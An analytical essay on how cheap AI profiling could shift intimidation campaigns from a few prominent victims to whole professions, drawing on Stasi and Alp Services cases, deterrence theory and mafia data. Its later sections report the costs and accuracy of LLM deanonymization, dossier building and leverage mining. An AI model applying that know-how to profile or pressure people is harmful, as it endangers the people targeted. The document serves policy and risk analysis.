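# How cheap personalised targeting by AI changes the economics of intimidation campaigns

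## Intimidation campaigns, chilling effects and what a campaign cost when people ran it

An intimidation campaign is a planned effort to change what people do in their work or public life by harming or frightening them. Governments, companies, political movements and people with a grudge all run such campaigns. The usual tools are dossiers, tailored smears and persistent harassment. A dossier is a file on one person that gathers their identity, contacts, history and possible points of leverage. A tailored smear is a damaging account, whether true, distorted or invented, built from details of the person's life. Persistent harassment is hostile contact, complaints or publicity that the attacker keeps up for weeks or months. All of this used to take skilled people a long time. AI systems now do much of the research and writing for a few dollars, which raises the question of who becomes worth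 attacking at that price.

An attacker with a limited budget can hurt a few visible people badly as a warning to many others. This older pattern is exemplary targeting. The alternative is saturation, which means attacking so large a share of a profession that every member expects to be attacked. Saturation would mostly hit mid-level people whose decisions matter but who have neither fame nor security staff, such as election clerks, journal reviewers, building inspectors and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

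### What counts as an intimidation campaign

Persuasion works by changing what a person believes about the merits, as when an inspector passes a building because she read a good argument for it. If she passes it because strangers keep phoning her daughter's school, she has been intimidated and her opinion of the building is the same as before. Extortion for money uses similar pressure, and is easiest to tell from intimidation by what would end the pressure, which is a payment in extortion and a resignation, a retraction or a different vote in intimidation.

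Legitimate criticism is harder to separate from intimidation, because it also has unwelcome consequences for its target, and should. A newspaper editor who exposes a bribe wants to deter officials from taking bribes. But the editor's complaint is about how the official does the job, and a good answer would settle it. An intimidator has little interest in the answer, and if the official's work turns out to be clean, will search the official's private life for other material, such as divorce papers.

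Alp Services, a private intelligence firm in Geneva working for the United Arab Emirates, targeted Heshmat Khalifa, a trustee of the British charity Islamic Relief Worldwide. The firm first tried to connect him to terrorism through aid work in Bosnia in the 1990s. When that failed, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE financed smear campaign against Islamic Relief charity, report says*, it searched his social media history and found real remarks that the charity itself condemned as hateful. The New Arab's *UAE 'financed smear campaign' against Islamic charity by 'hiring Geneva-based hacking firm'* reports that the firm's founder, Mario Brero, then gave them to journalists one at a time. Three officials lost their positions, and the charity's chief executive complained that the affair had delayed its humanitarian work.

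The story was probably both an accurate exposé and part of a hostile campaign. A reporter who had come across the remarks unprompted would have been right to print them, and Khalifa's removal wronged nobody. But the operation was a campaign because the firm picked the charity first and then searched until it found something. A story can therefore be true and still be part of a campaign, and a reader who sees only the published version often cannot tell whether it is.

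A mob that nobody organised also falls outside the definition, in this case because it has no plan. Thousands of strangers who each send a teacher one angry message may still drive her out of public life, and the effect on her may be identical to that of a campaign. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) describes women and members of marginalised groups withdrawing from online life after harassment, and people can withdraw in this way even when nobody organised the harassment. Many cases are mixed, with one person posting an address and waiting for others to act. If that person posts it in order to drive the teacher out, he is running a campaign, and it costs him little because the crowd is unpaid.

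### Fear of punishment and fear of standing out

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or work because they fear what may follow. The phrase comes from American constitutional law. The legal scholar Paul Freund used it in 1951, and over the next two decades the Supreme Court adopted the idea as it struck down overreaching anti-communist laws. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials had to prove every factual claim in court, they would keep quiet even about things that were true.

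Schauer (1978) gave the first full theory of the chilling effect in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, treating it as deterrence under uncertainty. Courts make mistakes, so people whose words are lawful still risk losing a case, and they have to pay for a defence even if they win. As a gloss on the argument, suppose that a speaker faces a case with probability *q*, then loses with probability *p* and pays *L*, and that the defence costs *c* either way. If speaking is worth *b*, a calculating speaker stays silent when *q*(*pL* + *c*) > *b*. A speaker can therefore fall silent even when *p* is close to zero, as long as the defence is expensive enough. Schauer also distinguished "benign" deterrence, which stops unlawful conduct, from the "invidious" chilling of conduct that the law protects.

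The legal doctrine fits private intimidation badly. Youn (2013) defines First Amendment chill as an indirect effect of *governmental* action, which leaves out an election clerk harassed by strangers. Courts are inconsistent even when the threat comes from the government. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, contrasts *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, where the Supreme Court denied standing to plaintiffs who had censored themselves for fear of surveillance, with *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, where a credible threat of prosecution was enough for standing. But who makes the threat matters less to how people behave. Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear physical harm from another speaker also speak less, and differently. The inequality therefore applies with little change if *q* is the chance that an attacker picks this particular person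 and *c* is the months that the person then spends dealing with it.

Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that most people know little law and rarely weigh costs against benefits. When they are unsure how to act, they look at what others do and conform. Part of the support for this comes from experiments that Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved (the movement was an optical illusion). Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged when they answered aloud in groups of three, and they kept to the group's figure when they later answered alone. Morales and Samahita (*Conformity and Silence*, 2025) ran online experiments in the United States in 2021 and 2023, and found that participants expressed less conservative views on race and gender once they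 knew that their answers might be published. On Penney's account, chilling effects therefore produce conforming speech as well as silence.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney has since named four things that deepen a chill: observation, uncertainty, personalisation and the power of whoever makes the threat. Chen (2026) reports in *Book review* that Penney, in a 2025 book on the subject, identifies personalised threats as the strongest. If that is right, it matters a good deal for AI, because language models have made personalisation cheap.

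Penney's case against deterrence seems overstated for this purpose. It relies on criminology, where reviewers have found that the threat of punishment has a "modest to negligible" effect on offenders, who are a poor guide to how building inspectors behave. Somebody with a mortgage and a professional licence probably does think about what a smear would do to them, and Penney accepts that personal online threats have the intensity and immediacy that deterrence requires. Most likely deterrence and conformity both act on the same person, but they differ in how an attack on one person affects colleagues. Colleagues who are deterred respond to the odds of being next, while those who conform go quiet because they see others doing so, however small those odds are. A chilling channel is any such route by which attacks on individuals change the behaviour of a profession or institution.

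### The stages of a campaign

The cost per target is what an attacker spends on one more victim. It is easier to estimate stage by stage: choosing the target, compiling the dossier, producing the content, delivering it, sustaining the campaign, and bearing the risk of getting caught. Two past campaigns left enough records to show the work at each stage. One is *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), the covert method the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used to wear down dissidents. Stasi head Erich Mielke formalised it in Directive 1/76. The other is Alp Services' work for the Emirates against Hazim Nada, an American-Italian oil trader living in Como.

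The Stasi chose its targets by sector. Mielke (1976), in *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"*, ordered officers to identify the areas of society most exposed to hostile influence and establish "who is who" in each. Nada was apparently targeted for commercial reasons, because the Emirates and their state oil company saw his firm, Lord Energy, as an economic threat, according to *Fighting Smear Campaigns Against Muslims in Europe* (2024) by the Bridge Initiative, a research project at Georgetown University.

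According to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi officers made inquiries for the dossier among the target's family, friends and colleagues. Unofficial collaborators did much of this work, and Mielke wanted his managers to recruit and train them for it. Nada's first sign of trouble was also that someone was gathering information about him. In the summer of 2017, according to The New Yorker's *The Dirty Secrets of a Smear Campaign* (2023), he learned that an impersonator had obtained copies of his call history from his phone company. A few weeks later, another impostor rang his bank to ask for account details.

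Both campaigns mixed truth with invention. Stasi officers spread false rumours to destroy a person's self-confidence or standing, and the directive recommended combining checkable facts with plausible falsehoods that the victim could not refute. Alp portrayed Lord Energy as a front for Islamist movements and later for terrorism. Nada's father had joined the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt in 1947, so the story was partly based on fact.

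Delivery cost is the part of the cost per target spent on getting material to the victim or to an audience that matters to the victim. It differed sharply between the Stasi and Alp. The Stasi already had informers in workplaces and circles of friends, and a rumour could travel by word of mouth. Alp had to find outlets. *Tentacles of Emirates plot attempt to ensnare Wikipedia* (HaeB and Kolbe, 2023) reports that it used Wikipedia. Nada's legal complaint, summarised in OffshoreAlert's *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al*, alleges that it also used paid "journalists" and a university professor. An oil trader depends on bank credit, so a few nervous compliance officers were a more valuable audience than the general public. Upkeep then continued for years. Lord Energy went bankrupt, and Nada suffered panic attacks and insomnia, according to Middle East Eye's *Abu Dhabi Secrets*.

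The last stage, the risk of getting caught, hardly existed for the Stasi at home, since it was the police. Its constraint was political, and officers used *Zersetzung* mainly when an arrest would have been, in Stasi-Mediathek's description, inopportune. A private firm faces more legal risk. In an earlier case Brero admitted in court to paying phone-company employees for customers' call records, and *The Dirty Secrets of a Smear Campaign* reports that Swiss prosecutors then arrested an intermediary and three of the employees. *UAE sued in $2.8bn US lawsuit over 'dark PR' disinformation op* (Chopra and MacMillan, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Nada filed a $2.8 billion lawsuit in Washington against the Emirates and their ruler. An attacker who expects such consequences has to weigh them along with the campaign's expenses.

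Both campaigns aimed to disable people more than to warn them, so neither is a case of pure intimidation. The Stasi concealed its role, and Nada learned who was behind his troubles only after hackers came to him with the firm's files. A victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot know what to stop doing. The two cases are therefore better evidence of what such campaigns cost than of how fear spreads to others.

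### What one victim cost

The Stasi had roughly 60,000 full-time staff in the mid-1970s and about 91,000 in 1989, or around a million staff-years over the thirteen years after the directive. Estimates of the number of *Zersetzung* victims run from several thousand to about 10,000. Dividing the staff-years by the number of victims gives at least a hundred staff-years per victim, which is far too high because most of the staff did other work, such as foreign espionage, passport control, opening mail and guarding buildings.

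If there were 10,000 victims, every one per cent of the ministry's labour that went into *Zersetzung* adds one staff-year per victim. With 5,000 victims it adds two. If the share was between 1 and 5 per cent (an illustrative guess), the ministry spent between one and ten staff-years on each victim, or €60,000 to €600,000 at an illustrative €60,000 per staff-year in today's money. The true figure could lie outside this range, which leaves out the informers. There were perhaps 170,000 to 190,000 of them in the late 1980s, and their hours cost the state little.

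For Alp, the estimate can start from an actual payment. The Emirates paid Brero at least €5.7 million from August 2017 onwards, according to Bridge Initiative (2024), and the firm sent them the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 European countries. That is about €4,000 per name, but it is not the cost of a campaign, because most of the people named presumably got little individual attention. Nada's complaint refers to "dozens" of smear victims. If that means 24 to 60 people (again an illustrative range), the payment comes to €95,000 to €240,000 per victim.

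| | Basis of the estimate | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi, *Zersetzung* | 1 to 5 per cent of staff time, 5,000 to 10,000 victims (illustrative) | €60,000 to €600,000 |
| Alp Services, everyone named | €5.7 million over 1,400 names | about €4,000 |
| Alp Services, smear victims only | €5.7 million over 24 to 60 victims (illustrative) | €95,000 to €240,000 |

The two Alp figures divide the same money in different ways, so they are rough bounds and should not be added together. They are also prices, so they include Brero's profit and expenses. Assuming, for illustration, that the firm charged €150,000 for a year of one person's work, smearing one victim took roughly 7 to 18 months of labour. Nada's case ran for years and probably cost more than the average.

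The Stasi and Alp estimates overlap, but both depend on loose guesses, so the overlap is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Even at the lower Alp figure of €95,000 per smear victim, an attacker would need €475 million to do the same to 5,000 inspectors, which makes targeting a whole profession unaffordable.

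## Exemplary targeting: why intimidation fell on a few people

Attackers who could pay for only five or ten campaigns had to choose their targets, and they usually chose a few prominent people. Work on one victim was of little use against the next, so attacking many people was expensive. A single ruined career could also change the behaviour of people the attacker never targeted, if enough colleagues heard about it.

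### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked why so few internet users are harmed by online crime when most of them neglect basic precautions. His explanation starts with how an attacker's costs grow with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, the total cost hardly depends on that number. Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million once the infrastructure exists. A targeted attack needs effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs about twice as much.

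A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so must get more out of each one. That is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people whom the attacker can identify. Wealth and fame are both concentrated this way. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 per cent, which seems low, but on any measure most people are well below the mean. A targeted attacker does best to ignore them, because time spent on them lowers the average return.

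Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of an attack that can work on one person but loses money at scale. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learned the name could occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

Attackers also have to spend resources on choosing victims. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley supposes that a fraction *d* of the population would be profitable to attack and that the attacker breaks even if a fraction *T* of attempts succeed. The attacker then needs an outward sign that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. Even after decades of research,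 a mammogram comes back positive only about 14 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. Most people who would be profitable to attack therefore escape, because attackers can't identify them cheaply.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a toy model with the same logic:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

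Attackers bear most of the development cost before they reach their first victim, so they need either many victims or a very rich one. Tailoring the attack would raise the profit per victim, but it takes human labour each time. Criminals therefore settled for methods that work on nearly everyone, such as encrypting a victim's files and selling back the key. An attacker could spend months on one bank or use the same crude attack on millions of people, but could almost never tailor attacks to that many victims. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove this limit. To demonstrate this, they had a model search the archived emails of Enron employees for blackmail material.

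### When the reward is other people's behaviour

These models describe attackers who want money. Herley leaves open which targets other attackers would choose, and several parts of the calculation differ when the goal is to change how people behave.

The hardest part of stealing money with stolen passwords comes after the break-in. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so the thief has to recruit people to pass the money on, and each recruit is good for only one or two transactions. An intimidator doesn't need to move any money. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made any money from it. If they had wanted to frighten technology journalists, they would not have needed to do anything more.

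Suitable victims are also easier to find for intimidation than for theft, because a thief cannot see from outside who will pay. A city's website may well list its building inspectors, and every one of them makes decisions that somebody cares about, so in Herley's terms *d* is close to 1. The attacker still cannot tell who will give in, but that matters less than it would to a thief, because a victim who holds out and suffers for it in public may frighten colleagues just as much.

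Onlookers enter the sum as people who change their behaviour at no extra cost to the attacker:

value = worth of one changed person × (victims who give in + onlookers who do) − cost of the campaigns

Suppose, for illustration, that one campaign costs €95,000 (the lower Alp figure per smear victim) and that a profession has 5,000 members. If only the victim changes course, the attacker has paid €95,000 to influence one person. If one in a hundred colleagues also changes course, the campaign has influenced about 50 more people. The cost per person then falls to about €1,900, even though the campaign costs the same and the attacker's methods have not improved.

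Harming one person intimidates colleagues only if they hear about it, however, so Herley's two conditions apply again, with fame in place of wealth. Most people in a profession can name only a few of the others, and news of harm to those few spreads furthest. People outside an unknown clerk's office may never hear of harm to the clerk. An intimidator needs the harm to be publicised, even when the person behind it stays hidden, whereas Herley counts publicity as a drawback of scalable attacks because it alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

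### How punishing one official persuades the next

A threat to hurt someone who refuses is hard to believe, because carrying it out costs money and does not undo the refusal. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why people might still believe it, using a game between one long-lived attacker, such as an industry lobby, and a series of officials who each decide once. Its examples of punishment include smear campaigns in the media and legal harassment.

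The attacker approaches the officials one at a time and offers each a payment for a favour, such as a permit. An official who agrees suffers a loss *m*, from a bad conscience or the risk of exposure. If the official refuses, the attacker can spend *c* to inflict harm *r*. A share *α* of the officials will consider the offer, and the rest always refuse. A "tough" attacker punishes every refusal, while a "weak" one punishes only when doing so is in the attacker's interest. Officials do not know which type they face, but they can see what happened to everyone before them.

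A weak attacker would not bother to punish the last official for refusing, because nobody is left to impress, so that official has reason to worry only about the chance that the attacker is tough. With the second-to-last official, a weak attacker does have a reason to punish. Letting a refusal pass would reveal the weakness, and the last official would then demand the full *m*. If the attacker punishes the refusal, the last official still suspects that the attacker is tough and settles for less.

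Whether punishing is worth *c* to a weak attacker depends on how strongly officials already suspect that it is tough and how many officials are still to come. With two left, a weak attacker always punishes if officials put the chance that it is tough at *c*/(*αr*) or more. Each additional official divides that threshold by *α*(*r*/*c* + 1). Below the threshold, a weak attacker punishes only some of the time.

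Dal Bó and colleagues work through a case with ten officials, all willing to consider an offer, in which *m* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1.3. The table shows the results of their formulas with an illustrative starting suspicion of 10 per cent.

| Officials left, including this one | Suspicion at which a weak attacker always punishes | Payment this official accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.70 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.70 |
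| 4 | 15% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.61 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.83 |
| 1 | never punishes | 2.87 |

With ten officials left, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to make the threat fully credible. The first six officials accept 1.70 for something that costs them 3. Because all ten accept, the attacker never punishes anyone. The attacker punishes only when *α* is below 1, and then only the officials who refuse on principle. An attacker with a frightening enough reputation therefore needs to punish very few people, and they will tend to be the most stubborn in the profession.

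In this example the harm is smaller than the cost of yielding, so the threat only lowers the bribe. If *r* is large enough, the payment turns negative, and officials hand over money along with the favour. In an intimidation campaign the attacker offers nothing, so an official gives way if the believed chance of punishment, multiplied by *r*, is greater than *m*. This inequality has the same form as the one for Schauer's cautious speaker, except that the attacker now has a motive to keep the believed chance high.

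The paper applies the model to a dispute over Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from defendants. He presided over the trial of William Bracy and Roger Collins, who had not paid him and were sentenced to death. They sought a new trial, arguing that his corruption had given him a reason to be harsh with defendants who did not pay. Judge Richard Posner replied that an incentive to favour the prosecution does not show that Maloney favoured it more than he would have anyway. The legal scholar Ian Ayres thought a corrupt judge would want a reputation for severity so that he could extract more from later defendants. In the model, Ayres is right, even for a judge with a short career ahead. This establishes the incentive, but showing whether Maloney acted on it in this trial requires other evidence.

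The model also requires later officials to see each refusal and each punishment, and to know that the same attacker is behind the punishments. Covert attackers such as the Stasi and Alp could still have frightened bystanders who worked out what the victims had been doing before their troubles began, but less effectively than with a signed threat.

### Rare punishment and certain punishment

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of a punishment from its severity. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks likelihood as the strongest influence on behaviour, speed second and severity last. Exemplary targeting therefore at first appears to be a poor deterrent, because it does severe harm to a tiny fraction of people.

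In *Deterrence*, Nagin identifies five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. In a field experiment, people who owed court fines paid them when they faced near-certain jail time, even if it was short. California's "three strikes" law threatens offenders who have two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, and arrest rates among them were about 20 per cent lower than in a comparable group. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies found no convincing drop in offending at the age when people become subject to adult courts and penalties. Nagin concludes that a small penalty can have a large effect if it is reliable, but that severity has diminishing returns, so making a harsh penalty harsher does little.

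If attackers chose victims at random, making examples of a few people would be unlikely to intimidate the rest. An attacker who picks one inspector in 5,000 each year and does €500,000 of damage to that person (both figures are illustrative) creates an expected loss of €100 a year for each inspector. Few people would pass an unsafe building to avoid that.

But an inspector deciding whether to fail a particular developer's building cares about the chance of an attack *if* she fails it. Suppose that only two of the 5,000 inspectors have ever failed that developer, and both lost their careers. By attacking two people, the attacker has made retaliation look close to certain for anyone else who fails the developer. So few victims are needed because nearly everyone complies, which leaves few refusals to punish. This works only if onlookers can tell why the victims were attacked. Otherwise, they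 can reasonably treat the attacks as bad luck.

Publicity also helps the attacker. According to the US Office of Justice Programs, harsher sentences deter so little partly because offenders don't know the penalties. Members of a profession, by contrast, may hear about a colleague's ruin in detail and for years. Paternoster and Iovanni also discuss the hypothesis that severity deters only when punishment is likely enough to make the threat credible, which would explain why studies that look for a separate effect of severity so often find none.

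In Nagin's account, people who are arrested lose friends, standing and income whatever sentence follows, and he suggests that fear of these losses may explain much of the deterrent effect of certainty. A smear works in a similar way, even if an inquiry later clears the person.

### What the attacker has to know

Punishing people for what they did requires finding out who did it. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) calls violence selective when the attacker tries to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when people suffer for belonging to a family, village or ethnic group. Both can deter, but indiscriminate violence usually deters poorly because someone who complies is almost as likely to suffer as someone who does not.

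Selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence, but it depends on detailed information that armies and rebels seldom have themselves. They get much of it from civilians who denounce their neighbours, often to settle private quarrels. In Vietnam, the American Phoenix programme needed a large organisation to target individual members of the Vietcong apparatus. A CIA operative said that it had the names of 75 per cent of the key members. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armed groups resort to indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources, and that most eventually switch to selective violence once they find that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive.

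The comparison with civil war is rough, but intimidators face a similar information problem. They need to know who made the unwelcome decision and what would hurt that person. The decision-maker is often easy to identify, since inspectors sign their reports and councillors vote in public, though most journals keep their reviewers' names secret. Finding out what would hurt that person took a lot of work when people did the research. To make a whole profession feel watched, an intimidator would have needed personal details, like the dog's name, about every member.

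Mistakes also do more damage to an intimidator than to a thief. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a model's errors spoil 10 per cent of attempted break-ins, the criminal loses only 10 per cent of the takings. An intimidator who ruins the wrong inspector teaches the other inspectors that passing the building would not protect them. Kalyvas finds that an armed group can make some mistakes and still deter people, provided they continue to believe that it chooses its victims carefully. Blatant mistakes destroy that belief. An attacker with ten victims could check each case by hand, which was another reason to keep the number small.

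### Murdered politicians in southern Italy

The effect of an exemplary attack on people who were not themselves attacked is hard to measure, but *Strike One to Educate One Hundred* (Daniele 2015) measures it for the Italian mafias. The study starts from a parliamentary inquiry that counted 132 murders of local politicians between 1975 and 2011, 97 of them linked to organised crime. Data on politicians' schooling begin in 1985, so the analysis covers 43 of these murders. It spans about 1,350 municipalities in Sicily, Calabria and Campania up to 2012.

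Daniele studied the schooling of people who won local office for the first time, comparing how it changed in a town after a murder with how it changed over the same years in towns without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between towns and of trends that all towns share. First-time politicians are the natural group to study because they chose to stand after the murder, knowing about it.

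After a murder, newly elected politicians had 1 to 1.5 fewer years of schooling, against an average of about 13. The drop persisted into the second election afterwards, and Daniele found no sign of a decline before the murder. Party results did not shift, which suggests that better-educated people had stopped standing for office rather than that voters had changed their minds.

Neighbouring towns lost five to six months of schooling, about 30 per cent of the effect in the town where the murder took place. But in Daniele's data, elections followed a murder in a neighbouring town about 13 times as often as they followed one in the same town. Multiplying effect by frequency gives a total loss of schooling in neighbouring towns roughly four times that in the towns where the mafia had killed someone. This figure is rough because the estimate for neighbours is only weakly significant, but it suggests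 that most of the damage fell on neighbouring towns.

Schooling is an imperfect measure of ability, and the study covers who takes office but not what they then decide. Murder is also far more frightening than a smear, and the mafias had a reputation built over decades, which by the reasoning of Dal Bó and colleagues makes each further attack more effective. An unknown attacker with a website should therefore expect a much smaller effect.

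The timing of other attacks fits the idea that they are meant to send a message. In regions where criminal organisations are entrenched, attacks on politicians are 25 per cent more likely in the four weeks after the election of a new mayor, according to Bocconi University's *mafia only threatens during election cycles*. In the reputation model, punishment is most worthwhile when many decisions are still to come, as they are at the start of a mayor's term.

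The effect seems to be reversible. *Organised Crime, Institutions and Political Quality* (Daniele and Geys, 2015) studied more than 1,500 southern municipalities, including some where the national government had dissolved the council over suspected mafia infiltration. Local politicians had more schooling after these interventions, so at least some capable people had been staying away and were willing to come back.

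### When examples backfire

Victims attract sympathy, which brings reporters and police. In 1992 the Sicilian mafia murdered the anti-mafia judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. The government sent soldiers to Sicily, and in January 1993 police caught the organisation's leader, Salvatore Riina, who had been in hiding for more than twenty years. Most of the mafia murders of local politicians in Daniele's count date from before 1994. The state had already begun to act against the mafia before the judges died, so their deaths do not explain all of this, but the murders clearly failed as a warning to others.

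The reputation model gives an idea of how much a martyr can set back an attacker. Suppose that anger over one victim makes a tenth of the officials refuse whatever happens, so that *α* falls from 1 to 0.9. While a weak attacker is still building a reputation, the part of its payoff that comes from that reputation is proportional to *α* raised to the number of officials left. With four left, as in the example above, that part falls by about a third. The attacker also has to punish each of the new refusers.

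The effect of targeting a few people depends largely on whether the others can protect themselves by complying. Communist rebels in China at one stage assassinated members of the landed gentry simply because they were gentry. The other gentry had nothing to gain by keeping quiet, and Kalyvas describes how the killings drove rival families into a coalition that broke the local peasant movement. If a campaign targets only inspectors who fail one developer's buildings, the others can easily stay safe by passing those buildings, and most of them probably will.

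People also need someone who can protect them. In Kalyvas's account, civilians go over to the other side when it can credibly protect them, and indiscriminate violence can still succeed where one side is far stronger. An inspector's protector would be an employer who pays for a lawyer, a union, or a court that acts quickly. A part-time election clerk facing a foreign government may have none of these, and her colleagues will know it.

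Making a harsh example of someone can also end the attacker's campaign early, if it provokes a police raid or foreign intervention. Kalyvas points to Kosovo and Darfur as conflicts where indiscriminate violence drew this kind of international attention. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when players' actions in a repeated game affect the chance that it ends for good, a reputation can become worthless even to a patient player.

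A smear is less likely than a murder to create a martyr, because the public must believe a martyr is innocent, and a tailored smear attacks that belief. Nobody could blame Falcone for his own death, but Heshmat Khalifa, whose hateful remarks were real, was never likely to become a martyr for British charities. Colleagues who might have rallied round a murdered friend will hesitate to defend one who may have done something shameful, at least until they learn that somebody paid for the story.

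## Dossiers: what it now costs to research a person

Researching every member of a profession used to be too expensive because it took so much labour. AI agents, language models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in many steps, now do much of that work. The results an attacker can get for a few dollars depend on the task. It might be identifying the person behind an anonymous account, inferring private facts about someone whose name is public, or finding leverage, meaning something the person would resign or back down to keep quiet.

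### Who is behind an anonymous account

Journal reviewers and whistleblowers are anonymous by design. Many other people do their jobs under their own names but also have an anonymous account where they write less carefully.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. The agent then searched the web using the remaining details, such as employers and interests. It identified 226 users correctly (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in 86 cases. When it gave a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to investigate, or about $1.50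 to $6 per correct identification.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their own LinkedIn page probably don't care much about anonymity. The agent did worse on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. It identified only 9 of 36 people who had discussed software careers, with 1 wrong, probably because most of their posts were generic.

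*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is a less favourable test for the attacker. It used 1,250 interviews about AI at work that the AI company Anthropic had held with professionals and published without names. On the first pass, the model gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of those it had only found the published dataset. After repeated runs, matches to named people held up for 43 interviews, or 3.4 per cent, though nobody can confirm them because the true identities are secret. One interview reveals less than years of forum posts, so 3.4 per cent is probably too low for someone who posts freely, and 67 per cent is too high for someone who is careful.

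How easily a model can identify someone depends heavily on their occupation. Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with a public presence. On average, the models they tested confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are indexed online and together point to one person, while large casts share the same film credits. On this reasoning, journal reviewers and software maintainers should be fairly easy to identify and election clerks harder.

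An intimidator will more often start with a name and look for that person's account. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its proposed matches were right, their system found 45 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method. But the test only included people who had an account in the pool, and most building inspectors presumably don't have a Hacker News account to find.

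That difference can leave the attacker with more false matches than correct ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 inspectors have an account on a site, and that the system finds 45 per cent of those but wrongly assigns an account to 1 per cent of everyone else. The attacker gets 450 correct matches and 90 false ones. If only 100 inspectors have an account, the attacker gets 45 correct matches and 99 false ones. The attacker can reduce the errors by accepting only the strongest matches, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate from Reddit data that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, a strict threshold would find about 9 per cent of the people who could be found, and 90 per cent of the matches would be correct.

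### What a name and an employer reveal

Most mid-level targets are not hiding, so the attacker already has a name. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that was given only a person's full name and main affiliation. The first 30 subjects, who had all consented, were lead authors at a computer science conference. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 details about each of them in 21 minutes for under $3, and 93 per cent of the details were correct. Human experts spent 18 minutes per person and found 15 details, all correct.

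This comparison suggests that a quick search was never very expensive. At the illustrative €60,000 per staff-year used for the Stasi, and assuming 1,750 working hours a year, 18 minutes of labour costs about €10. The model's advantage is that it finds more facts. A person working at the same rate would need nearly two hours to find 96, at a cost of about €65, and later facts are probably harder to find.

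Computer scientists leave unusually good records online. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who checked their own dossiers. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them. Scholars still made up about half of the study's participants, so the agent would probably find less about an inspector with little online presence.

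The agent inferred some findings that did not appear on any single page. One volunteer ran a public account about a hobby. Its posts showed cafés near the person's workplace in one city, regular weekends in another city and frequent meals at expensive restaurants. The agent used these details to work out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income, all of which the volunteer confirmed. The location of a family home is more useful to an intimidator than a long list of facts about a career.

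*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) adds to the evidence from *Profiling for Pennies* that models are good at this kind of inference. People and models looked at the text and pictures in a set of posts and guessed twelve private attributes of their author. People got 36 per cent right on average, and every model did better. For occupation, Google's Gemini was right 92 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. The posts were synthetic, however, and real ones may contain fewer clues.

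Errors are the main weakness of these dossiers. A dossier of 96 facts at 93 per cent accuracy contains about seven false statements, and the attacker does not know which ones they are. Such errors hardly matter to a company sending advertisements, but a blatant one weakens an intimidator's threat.

### Finding leverage

In the best-known demonstration, Carlini and colleagues used the Enron archive, which holds about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the American energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. From one trader's emails, it correctly concluded that a woman with whom he discussed groceries was his wife and that he was having an affair with a colleague. This required combining hints from many messages, which none of the other models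 tested could do reliably.

Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars. Cheaper models of the time could search it for passwords and card numbers for $60 to $100, but that is a much simpler task.

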